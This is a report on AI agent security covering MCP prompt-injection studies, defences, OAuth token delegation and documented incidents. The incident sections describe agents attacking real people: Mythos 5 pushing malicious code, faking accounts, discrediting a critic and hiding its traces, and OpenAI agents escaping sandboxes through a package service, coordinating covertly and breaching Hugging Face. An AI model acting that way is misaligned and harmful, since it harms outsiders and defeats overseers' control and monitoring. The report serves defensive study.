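Maloyan and Namiot also tested whether MCP makes attacks easier. They ran 847 attack scenarios, most of them adapted from two existing benchmarks, against agents that used MCP and against agents that called equivalent tools directly. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP and 26.4% without it. The increase ranged from 16.6 percentage points for instructions hidden in documents to 41.6 points for attacks that spread from one server to another. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 23–41%, which does not match its own results.)

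They trace the difference to three weaknesses in the specification, which they say developers cannot remove merely by hardening their own software:

- Servers declare their own capabilities, and nobody verifies the claims.
- Through a feature called sampling, a server can ask the host to run a prompt through the model and can label that prompt as the user's. None of the three host applications that the researchers examined showed users the difference.
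- The specification sets no boundaries between servers, so output from one can lead the agent to call another, and the context keeps no record of where each piece of text came from.

The lack of boundaries is the weakness most relevant to an agent that works across platforms. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the hostile server was the only one connected, and 78.3% of the time when it was one of five.

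The claim that developers cannot fix these problems alone is only partly convincing. Maloyan and Namiot's extension, AttestMCP, reduced overall attack success to 12.4%. It adds signed certificates for capabilities, labels the origin of each prompt, and requires users to approve data flows between servers. They tested it as an add-on to the client, which suggests that the developer of a host could do a good deal without waiting for a new standard. The certificates, however, only work if somebody issues them and servers present them.

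Separating servers also makes the agent less useful. With no restrictions, agents completed 94.2% of their tasks, and attacks between servers succeeded 61.3% of the time. Blocking all flows between servers cut attack success to 8.7% and task completion to 61.8%. Asking the user about each flow cut attack success to 31.7% and task completion to 87.4%. The researchers describe asking the user as AttestMCP's default, but the 8.7% they report for AttestMCP against these attacks is the figure for blocking all flows. The 12.4% overall attack success rate may therefore be too low for the default setting.

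All the rates come from older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B), and MCP's maintainers have revised the specification since 2024. The comparison between agents with and without MCP is more likely to still hold than the percentages.

### Can filters catch malicious text?

A filter examines text before it reaches the model and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Some filters are small models trained on examples of malicious prompts, while others ask a language model whether the text is malicious.

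Jia and colleagues tested four detectors, including a scanner designed for MCP, on 200 of their malicious tools and 200 harmless ones. The detectors missed 97% to 100% of the malicious tools and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite problem with a detector that looks for instructions in text. It caught 91 of 100 malicious descriptions but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones, so a company using it would have to reject most of the tools it wanted. The false alarms are unsurprising, because ordinary descriptions also tell an agent when and how to use a tool. ContextLeak's descriptions are persuasive without giving explicit orders, so a filter that looks for orders has little to detect.

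Other defences had little effect on the logging attack. Without any defence, it succeeded 62.6% of the time against GPT-4o on GitHub. Prompt sandwiching, which places reminders around untrusted text, lowered the rate to 59.6%, and having another model screen the descriptions first lowered it to 55.4%. A defence that checks how tool calls depend on one another lowered it to 60.5%.

These results are about tool descriptions, and filters may do better on other content. A web page about the weather would not normally contain instructions for an agent, so a filter could flag any that appear. Filtering is harder for the support agent, because its legitimate mail is full of requests such as "please update my address" and "send the invoice to our accountant". The filter would have to determine whether the customer is entitled to make the request, and the text usually doesn't show that.

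### What training has achieved

Developers also train models to resist attacks, then measure how often simulated attacks succeed. In the best tests, the attacker sees each failure and changes the next attempt. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Anthropic was the only AI developer publishing such figures. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model, showed that persistent attackers succeeded more than half the time.

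Later models have resisted attacks much better in at least one setting. Digital Applied (2026), a blog reviewing the Claude Fable 5 system card, reports that adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic has since updated Fable twice, most recently with Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

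Newer models do not improve in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it describes, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the deployed product may be safer than the model alone.

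A developer that tests its own model chooses the attacks and the settings. VentureBeat also raised the concern that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the system that evaluated the model. Outside tests help, though many come from companies with something to sell. The security company Reco ran 431 adversarial tests on Fable 5, including injections through tool output and poisoned memory, and rated its overall risk as low, at 0.044. That score combines several dangers, such as harmful content and wasted resources, so it does not mean that 4.4% of injections worked.

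The 22 successes out of 100 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 are not directly comparable with the 0.41% for Fable 5, because the models and the attacks differ. Still, they are a reason to interpret low scores carefully, because a model can become very good at ignoring commands in web pages and code and still be misled by a plausible tool description. Jia and colleagues found that the newer and more capable models in their main tests tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow a tool's documentation more faithfully.

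They also tested three versions of an older model, Llama-3-8B, that others had trained to resist prompt injection. Two of them chose the malicious tool 6% to 10% of the time, compared with 34% to 67% for the original model. The third was no safer than the original. The researchers attribute the improvement to weaker tool use in general, but the two safer versions chose the correct tool 15% and 17% of the time, only slightly less than the original's 18%. Because the original model was so poor at choosing the correct tool, the test can't show how well the same training would work on a capable model.

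### Why repeated attempts matter

A low success rate for one attempt can become a high one over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000, and sending 1,000 emails to a support address costs very little. To keep the total risk below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 20,000.

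A published success rate needs a unit, such as per attempt or per scenario. If 0.41% were the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the formula gives about a 56% chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed. The model would be far safer if 0.41% were instead the share of scenarios that an attacker could break within 200 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores a message once will probably ignore the same message again. Simple repetition therefore helps less than the formula predicts. In January 2025, NIST tested an agent based on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that repeating each attack up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. That is a large increase, but if each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one would have succeeded almost every time. The attacks evidently kept failing on some tasks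 however often the testers repeated them.

Attacks succeed more often when they are adapted to their target. In the same exercise, new attacks designed for that agent succeeded 81% of the time, against 11% for the best existing attack. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, reported a similar pattern for attacks adapted to 12 published defences. These attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original studies had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The models in both studies are now old, but testing a defence only against fixed attacks still doesn't show whether it can stop a determined attacker.

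Attackers can also make their attempts where the victim can't see them. To train ContextLeak, Jia and colleagues generated 512 candidate descriptions in each of 300 rounds, about 154,000 in total, and tried them on their own copy of an agent, using a single graphics processor. A company that watches for repeated failures on its own systems would have seen only the finished description.

### How far should a company rely on the model?

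There is a good case for valuing a resistant model highly, because it protects every route by which text reaches the model, including ones nobody thought to write a rule for. It can also weigh a request in context, unlike the instruction detector that rejected 85% of harmless tools, and it avoids the large loss of usefulness caused by blocking all flows between servers. For an agent that summarises public web pages and can do little else, an attack success rate well below 1% may be good enough.

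Relying on a model's own resistance is harder to justify when the agent can reach private data or take actions that are hard to undo. A measured attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers tried, and a real attacker will look for others. The rate can also change whenever the developer updates the model, even if the company using it changes nothing. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, in a passage Willison quoted, that no agentic AI systems were secure against these attacks. Models have become much harder to fool since then, but the published results are still success rates, which don't guarantee that a model will resist any given attack.

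Model developers do not ask customers to rely on the model alone. In OX's paraphrase, Anthropic called model-level detection "a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary". According to a summary by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI said in its March 2026 guidance that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and advised developers to limit the damage from a successful attack rather than expect to recognise every malicious input.

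A more resistant model is worth having for the support agent because fewer malicious emails will succeed, but the company should still assume that one eventually will.

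## Whose authority does the agent use on each platform?

If a malicious email steers the support agent, the damage depends on what the agent's accounts and tokens allow. A company can let the agent borrow an employee's access, share a service account with other software, or act under its own identity with delegated rights.

### Borrowed, shared and delegated access

Suppose that Ruth, who works in customer support, connects the agent to her own accounts. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) calls this impersonation. Within the limits of its token, the agent has Ruth's rights, and the platforms cannot distinguish it from her. If the token allows broad access, a hijacked agent can read her private messages and access repositories unrelated to support. The logs will show all of this as Ruth's activity, and she may struggle to prove that it wasn't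 hers.

A service account belongs to software instead of a person. An agent that uses one can't read Ruth's private messages. But several programs often share a service account, which then needs enough access for all of them. If the support agent shares its account with a billing program that updates subscriptions every night, a hijacked agent can update subscriptions too. The database's log will show that the shared account changed a record, but not which program did it or for whom. Disabling the account during an incident would also stop the billing.

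With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and Ruth lets it use some of her rights. The token can identify both of them, so a platform can check both what Ruth may do and what the agent may do for her. The company can revoke the agent's access without revoking Ruth's.

| Arrangement | What a hijacked agent can reach | What a platform's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed access | Whatever Ruth can, within the token's limits | Ruth acted |
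| Shared service account | Whatever any program on the account needs | The account acted, for an unknown person |
| Own identity with delegated rights | Whatever Ruth delegated | The agent acted for Ruth |

Delegation gives the best logs, but it limits the damage only if Ruth delegates little of her access. If she delegates her right to look up any customer, the agent can do the same.

### When a customer's email starts the work

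The agent may start work using Ruth's rights without a request from her, for example when a customer emails the support address. If the email contains hidden instructions to fetch another customer's payment history and the agent follows them, the database will check whether Ruth may see that record. Because she may, the lookup succeeds, and the agent becomes a confused deputy acting with her rights. Identifying the agent in the token would improve the log but wouldn't prevent the lookup.

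The agent would do better to use the customer's own authority for the database. A token that identifies the customer as the person the agent is acting for could allow access to only that customer's record. The database would then reject the injected request, even if the model issued it. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar check for a voice bot that retrieves company documents, in which the system compares the user's ID with each document's access list.

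To limit the agent to one customer's records, the company must first verify who the customer is. Senders can forge email addresses, so customers might have to log in to a help page before the agent opens their records. The database must also be able to restrict a token to one customer. Even then, a customer might forward a malicious message from a stranger, and the agent would read the stranger's instructions while holding a token for the customer's record.

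Customers have no rights on the code host or in the team chat, so the agent has to act there as itself, with permission to create issues in one repository and post in one channel. It can also send replies as itself. The agent needs Ruth's rights only when she asks for something.

### How a person delegates access

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, a common standard that lets people give an application access to their account elsewhere without sharing a password. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a client, an MCP server and an authorisation server, which issues the access tokens.

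When Ruth connects the agent to the code host, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The client contacts the code host's MCP server and learns which authorisation server to use.
2. The client opens that authorisation server's page in Ruth's browser. She logs in and sees which application wants access and which scopes it requests, such as permission to create issues.
3. If Ruth consents, the authorisation server sends a temporary code to the client through her browser.
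4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It must also present a secret that it created at the start, so that someone who intercepts the code cannot use it.
5. The token has an audience, meaning the service that it is for. The client names this service in its request, and the MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other.
6. The token expires. The client may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking Ruth again.
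7. Ruth or an administrator can revoke the access.

Revoking a token may not take effect immediately. Many services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the authorisation server, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but does not require them.

Scopes work best when somebody is available to approve them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to start with a few low-risk scopes and request others when a task first needs them. This works when Ruth is at her desk, but an agent that answers email at night has nobody to ask. The company must either approve every scope the agent might need in advance or let some tickets wait until morning.

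Access can also build up during a long task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, clients using the protocol's July 2026 version should keep the scopes they have already requested when they ask for more. This prevents an agent from losing a permission halfway through its work, but the agent may still be able to change code an hour after it last needed to, unless the host starts again with a narrower token.

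### Why one token should not travel through several services

Many MCP servers get their data from another service. In the simplest design, the server forwards the client's token to that service without checking that the token was meant for the server. MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough.

Suppose a company's ticketing, billing and email services all accept the same tokens. An attacker who breaks into the ticketing service can collect the tokens sent there and use them to access the billing service. If the billing service accepts requests only from the company's MCP server, the attacker can send a stolen token to that server, which forwards it. The MCP server is then a confused deputy, because the attacker is using its trusted position to reach the billing service.

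Passthrough also makes the logs unreliable. The MCP server may be unable to tell which client called it, and the billing service's log may attribute the request to the wrong source. To avoid this, an MCP server that calls another service has to act as a client itself and obtain a separate token meant for that service.

Separate tokens also avoid giving the agent unintended rights. Jones and colleagues explain that a token requested for several services carries every requested scope at each service. If the support agent had one token for its four platforms with the scopes "read" and "write", the token would carry eight rights. An ordinary ticket needs five of them: reading and sending email, reading the database, creating issues and posting in chat. One of the other three, writing to the database, would let the agent change customer records.

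Attackers can misuse a person's consent in a similar way. Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's service and use one client identity there for all their own clients. After Ruth approves the proxy once, the other company's authorisation server may store a cookie in her browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker could then register a client with the proxy, get Ruth to click a link and receive access in her name without her seeing a consent screen. MCP therefore requires these proxies to get Ruth's consent for each client separately.

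### How token exchange names both the user and the agent

Token exchange is a way to get a new token for the next service in a chain. If Ruth asks the agent to file an issue, the host sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents Ruth, and an actor token, which represents the agent. It also names the code host as the target and requests the scope for creating issues. The authorisation server checks both tokens against its policy and can then issue one with contents like these:

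| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | Ruth |
| Actor | Support agent |
| Audience | Code host |
| Scope | Create issues |
| Expiry | Five minutes from now |

The standard does not require the host to send an actor token, and it lets the authorisation server decide whether to include both identities in the new token. A supplier can therefore support token exchange and still produce logs that show only Ruth, so a company should ask to see what the tokens contain.

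The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if an administrator revokes Ruth's original token, the tokens the agent obtained with it may continue to work. Jones and colleagues leave it to individual systems to pass revocations on. They also warn that if an authorisation server does not make clients prove who they are, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

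Longer chains are harder to record. The support agent might hand a ticket to a second agent, which then calls another service. A token can list the earlier actors, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving and checking that list over several exchanges. The paper proposes six alternative ways to do so, which differ in how much of the chain each service may see.

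*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) identifies a related gap: token types have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone. Both documents are drafts, so for now each platform that a company's agents use may record the delegation differently.

### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

MCP's first version had no common framework for authorisation, and its maintainers have revised the rules four times since.

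| Version | Main changes to authorisation | Weakness addressed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | No standard way to control access to a server |
| June 2025 | Separate authorisation servers, and tokens requested for a named server | Heavy demands on server developers, and malicious servers obtaining tokens they could use elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Scopes requested as needed, and clients identified by a web address | Broad access granted at the start, and clients of unknown origin |
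| July 2026 | Checks on which authorisation server sent a response, and separate client credentials for each one | Clients sending a code or credential to the wrong authorisation server |

The framework that Model Context Protocol (2025) added in March had a practical flaw. Clients looked for login details at the MCP server's own address, so in effect every MCP server also had to be an authorisation server. *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025) proposed that the MCP server instead publish the location of a separate authorisation server. Parecki directs identity standards at Okta, which sells identity services and so gains from the separation, but the proposal used existing OAuth standards and anyone could run that server.

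The June version of Model Context Protocol (2025) adopted the idea and required clients to name the intended server when they request a token. A hostile server that receives such a token should be unable to use it anywhere else if the authorisation server supports the feature and other services check the token's audience.

The next weakness was in how clients register. An agent's host may connect to servers that its developer has never heard of, so MCP had encouraged dynamic client registration, in which a client registers automatically. Parecki noted that this leaves no record of who developed the client. In November, Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended that a client instead identify itself by a web address where it publishes its details. The address gives the authorisation server at least some evidence of who is behind the client.

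Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecated dynamic registration in July, though older authorisation servers can still use it. The July version also addresses mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who controls one authorisation server tricks a client into sending that server a code or token issued by a legitimate one. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that these attacks matter more in MCP than in most uses of OAuth because one host may deal with a dozen authorisation servers at once. Clients must now check the issuer's name when a response includes it, but some responses may omit it because the rules only recommend that authorisation servers include it.

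These changes protect only servers that adopt the optional scheme. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) advises against using the scheme for servers that communicate directly with the host on the same machine. Those servers normally take their credentials from that machine's settings.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026) provides the best evidence on older servers. It found about 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55%, or roughly 3,200, offered their tools without authentication. Some of these may offer only low-risk tools, such as weather reports. The study also tested the login process on 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The researchers tested the servers they could, not a random sample, and flaws differ in seriousness. Still, the result suggests that a server that uses OAuth may not implement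 it correctly.

The study came out two months before the July 2026 rules, so it cannot show how many servers have since adopted them. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a gradual rollout across the company's products. Servers seem to be adopting the rules more slowly. In a November 2026 roadmap, Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote that existing servers rely on long-lived refresh tokens and on API keys, password-like strings that users paste into a settings page. A pasted key usually identifies neither the person nor the agent using it.

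### Central approval by the employer

In a company with many applications, each employee may have to approve each connection separately. The security team then has no central record of who connected what, and an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. An MCP extension called enterprise-managed authorisation moves the approval decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in to work applications.

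An administrator first decides which groups of employees may use which MCP servers. When Ruth logs in, her client obtains a signed statement of her identity from the identity provider. The client exchanges this statement for an access token at the MCP server's own authorisation server, so Ruth sees no separate consent screen. The Model Context Protocol project has declared the extension stable and lists Okta as the first supported identity provider, with Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients. Asana, Figma, Linear and several other suppliers support it on their servers. Atlassian is also on that list, but it described its version as a private beta.

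The extension gives a company a single place to grant and withdraw access, which is a clear improvement. It also connects employees to every approved server when they first log in. An administrator could approve the customer database, the mailbox and a web browser on different days, each for a good reason, and end up giving every support employee's agent Willison's lethal trifecta. Administrators therefore need to review the combination of servers each group receives.

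### Identity for the agent itself

Enterprise-managed authorisation still starts with a person logging in. MCP's rules in general also assume that a person approves access in a browser, as the MCP project acknowledged in August 2026. An agent that runs unattended in a data centre and answers email at night needs another way to prove its identity.

Workload identity gives an agent its own identity. A workload is a running piece of software, and SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for giving workloads cryptographic identities. A companion system, SPIRE, checks a program's properties, such as where it is running, before issuing the identity. A support agent could then prove its identity without a stored password that someone might copy.

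MCP's maintainers plan to use workload identity and token exchange to let agents connect either as themselves or on behalf of a user. They also want to finish proof of possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that someone who steals only the token cannot use it. The next version of MCP is due on March 30, 2027, but the maintainers describe the roadmap as their current thinking, not a commitment.

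Both methods protect against impostors, including people who steal tokens (the next section covers such thefts). They do nothing about a hijacked support agent, which will pass every identity check because it is still the same program in the same place with the same key.

In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is considering how existing identity standards apply to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible project that would cover agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources. The centre is considering standards including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, and intends to produce a practice guide based on systems built in its laboratories.

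The paper consists mostly of questions, some of them about whole chains of tools. For example, if an agent gains new tools and combines data from several sources, how should a company decide how sensitive the combined data is and whether the user may see it? Ruth might be allowed to see a customer's address in one system and a list of late payers in another, while company rules forbid her from combining them.

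Galluzzo, a co-author of the paper, reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that it received over 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The project's status is still "soliciting comments". NIST also ran a separate consultation on agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a consensus that NIST's existing identity guidelines are a sound foundation but incomplete for agents. Several of the respondents it names on this subject, such as Okta and Cloudflare, sell identity or security products.

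### Permission does not establish purpose

Even if the company follows all this advice, the agent can still misuse its access. Suppose the agent has its own identity, and Ruth has delegated it the right to read customer records so that it can help her with tickets. Its token identifies them both, works only at the database and expires in five minutes. If a malicious email then persuades the agent to look up another customer, the database will accept the request because the token is valid. The company will have a detailed record of the breach, but these measures won't have prevented it.

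A token's scopes describe types of action, such as reading records or creating issues. The token does not record what Ruth asked for, so a server cannot use it to check whether a particular lookup serves her purpose. Under MCP's guidance, relying on scopes alone is a common mistake, and servers should also apply their own authorisation rules. But the database server receives only the lookup, so it would need some information about the task to make that check.

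One proposal is to bind the agent's credentials to a task. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should also be temporary and depend on the task. For the export ticket, the host could request tokens that allow the agent to read one customer's record, create one issue and reply to one address, all within ten minutes. An injected instruction to open another record would then fail. These limits could be included in a transaction token, which is short-lived and carries the details of one request through a chain of services.

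The safest approach is for ordinary code to set those limits using facts the model cannot change, such as the account the customer logged in with and the type of request they chose from a menu. If Ruth has to write the limits for every ticket, she may as well do much of the work herself. If the model writes them after reading the email, the attacker can influence them, because a hijacked agent will ask for whatever the attacker needs and give an innocent reason.

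That works for routine tickets, but for many tasks the agent only learns what it needs while working. The export fault might come from a setting in the customer's parent company's account, so the agent would have a good reason to open that account. A customer who writes "send the invoice to our accountant" wants the agent to reply to an address the company has never seen. If the limits forbid both, the agent can't complete these tasks and staff will press for exceptions. If they allow any account or address that seems relevant, the model, which the attacker is trying to influence, decides what is relevant.

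Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Even a precise task leaves some room for harm, because a token that lets the agent create exactly one issue does not restrict what the agent writes in it.

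## What has gone wrong in real systems?

Documented failures of AI agents include attacks by criminals for gain, attacks by researchers to prove that a weakness exists, and harm done by agents without any attacker. A researcher's demonstration shows that an attack can work, but it usually has no victims, so it shouldn't count as a loss.

Six cases have unusually good public records. Two are demonstrations and one is a criminal attack, all from 2025. In the other three, from 2026, nobody attacked the agent.

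### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider steal internal data by sending an employee a single email, even if the employee never opened it.

An email to an employee contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the instructions and wrote an answer that included an image whose web address contained private data from the documents. The employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

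The attack linked the company's email, its document store and the employee's browser. Copilot had the employee's access rights, so it could read anything the employee could open, and none of its searches broke a rule. The failure came at the last step, when the data left the company. Microsoft had restricted which sites Copilot's answers could load images from, but one permitted Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request. Because the browser sent the data, a log of Copilot's searches could have looked normal.

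Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim published, and said no customers had been affected. If the browser had been blocked from automatically loading addresses the model wrote, this theft would have failed, whatever the email had persuaded Copilot to do.

### The GitHub MCP demonstration

A month earlier, the security company Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar theft using GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub users can keep some code repositories public and others private, and anyone can file an issue in a public one.

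The researchers filed an issue containing malicious instructions in a public repository they controlled. Acting as the repository's owner, they then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look through the open issues. The agent read the issue and copied information from the owner's private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the private projects, along with the test user's salary and plans to move abroad.

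This chain used one server on one platform, yet it had all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. The agent's token covered both the public and the private repositories, so every call was authorized. Security failed at the pull request, which made private data public. Invariant pointed out that the server's code had no flaw for GitHub to patch.

Nobody was harmed, since the researchers had set up the accounts themselves. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the leak. Invariant, which sold software for policing agents, also recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. Both measures are awkward for developers who work across several repositories. The host could ask for approval before each call, but Invariant observed that many users choose "always allow".

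### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, held access tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

According to Salesloft, attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took tokens, which they used for at least ten days in August to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected, and found that the attackers were searching the exported records for passwords and cloud keys. The attackers also used Drift tokens to read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

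The criminals stole the tokens that gave Drift standing access to its customers' accounts, and Salesforce accepted the tokens without being able to tell who was using them. The attack did not involve Drift's language model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it.

The harm spread beyond Salesforce because customers had pasted credentials into support tickets, which Salesforce stored as ordinary text. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse.

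There is good evidence that accepting connections only from approved internet addresses would have stopped the thieves. Okta restricted its Salesforce account this way, so the thieves failed when they tried a stolen token there. Other Salesforce customers could have used the same setting. Proof of possession, which requires a secret key as well as the token, could also have helped, unless the thieves had found Drift's key in the same cloud environment as the tokens.

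### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, but some of them targeted real people on the internet.

To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which normally block dangerous activity. The public cannot get the models in this configuration.

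UK AISI's *Incident Report* confirms the press figures of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which its model, Claude Mythos 5, took such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
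| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The agent also sent files to real people through a file-transfer service and planted instructions for other AI coding tools to find. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

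AISI had not given the agent a GitHub account, so there were no scopes to restrict. The agent could act because it had an open internet connection, which let it sign up for accounts as any stranger could. AISI had provided the connection so that agents could download tools, but nothing limited it to that purpose.

AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, mostly because people intervened. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer about the code, and that the agent then used a fake account to discredit the student. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI's monitoring raised an alarm only when the agent sent data through the anonymity network Tor, and staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm.

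A list of permitted internet destinations would have stopped the attack, provided the list excluded sites where the agent could post. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these tests, and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

### Why the agent attacked real people

The challenge was hard, and in a number of runs an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not be solved within the rules. The agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the error cannot be the whole explanation. AISI had not explicitly told the agent to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that a model with alignment training would not need that instruction.

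During the incident, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode with simulated tools to find out whether this was an honest mistake. In long tasks, the host periodically replaces the agent's history with a summary to fit the context window. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the agent continue.

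After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked directly, saying that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But its behaviour didn't change, and with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Written instructions helped a great deal but did not make the agent safe, although an instruction in the original prompt might have had more effect than one in a summary.

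The model's reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, but many human programmers have such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favoured continuing the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and think it probably comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had little information about the training.

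A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may fail to flag an action if the agent writes that its target is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in one of the company's own incidents for this reason. Checking the destination of a request against a list would be safer than relying on the agent's description of it.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was limited to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for four others, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which never did. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary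 work. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The most damaging of the 2026 cases also began in a test. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had not intended to release. As in AISI's test, the agents ran with reduced safeguards, but unlike AISI, OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet.

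Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and could get the software packages it needed through an internal installation service. The service had its own internet connection for downloading packages, so an agent that could control the service could get out of its sandbox through it. By July 8, agents had escaped this way.

OpenAI had also meant to keep most agents apart from one another. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that many of them shared a credential for the package service that let them store files there. In May, one agent left a note asking for a missing file, and others found the note and replied. This required no security flaw, only an indirect dependency of the kind Wu and colleagues describe, except that the calls came from different agents.

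The agents used this message board to share discoveries, including login details. After reaching the internet, they found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and combined them with flaws in the platform to gain far more access than those users had. The agents were looking for answers to their test questions.

At Hugging Face, agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines, and an agent copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions that the agents also reached a customer of the cloud company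 Modal Labs and a user of another, unnamed service.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier.

| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning, which staff traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
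| July 5 | Agents with administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked them to the break-in the next day |
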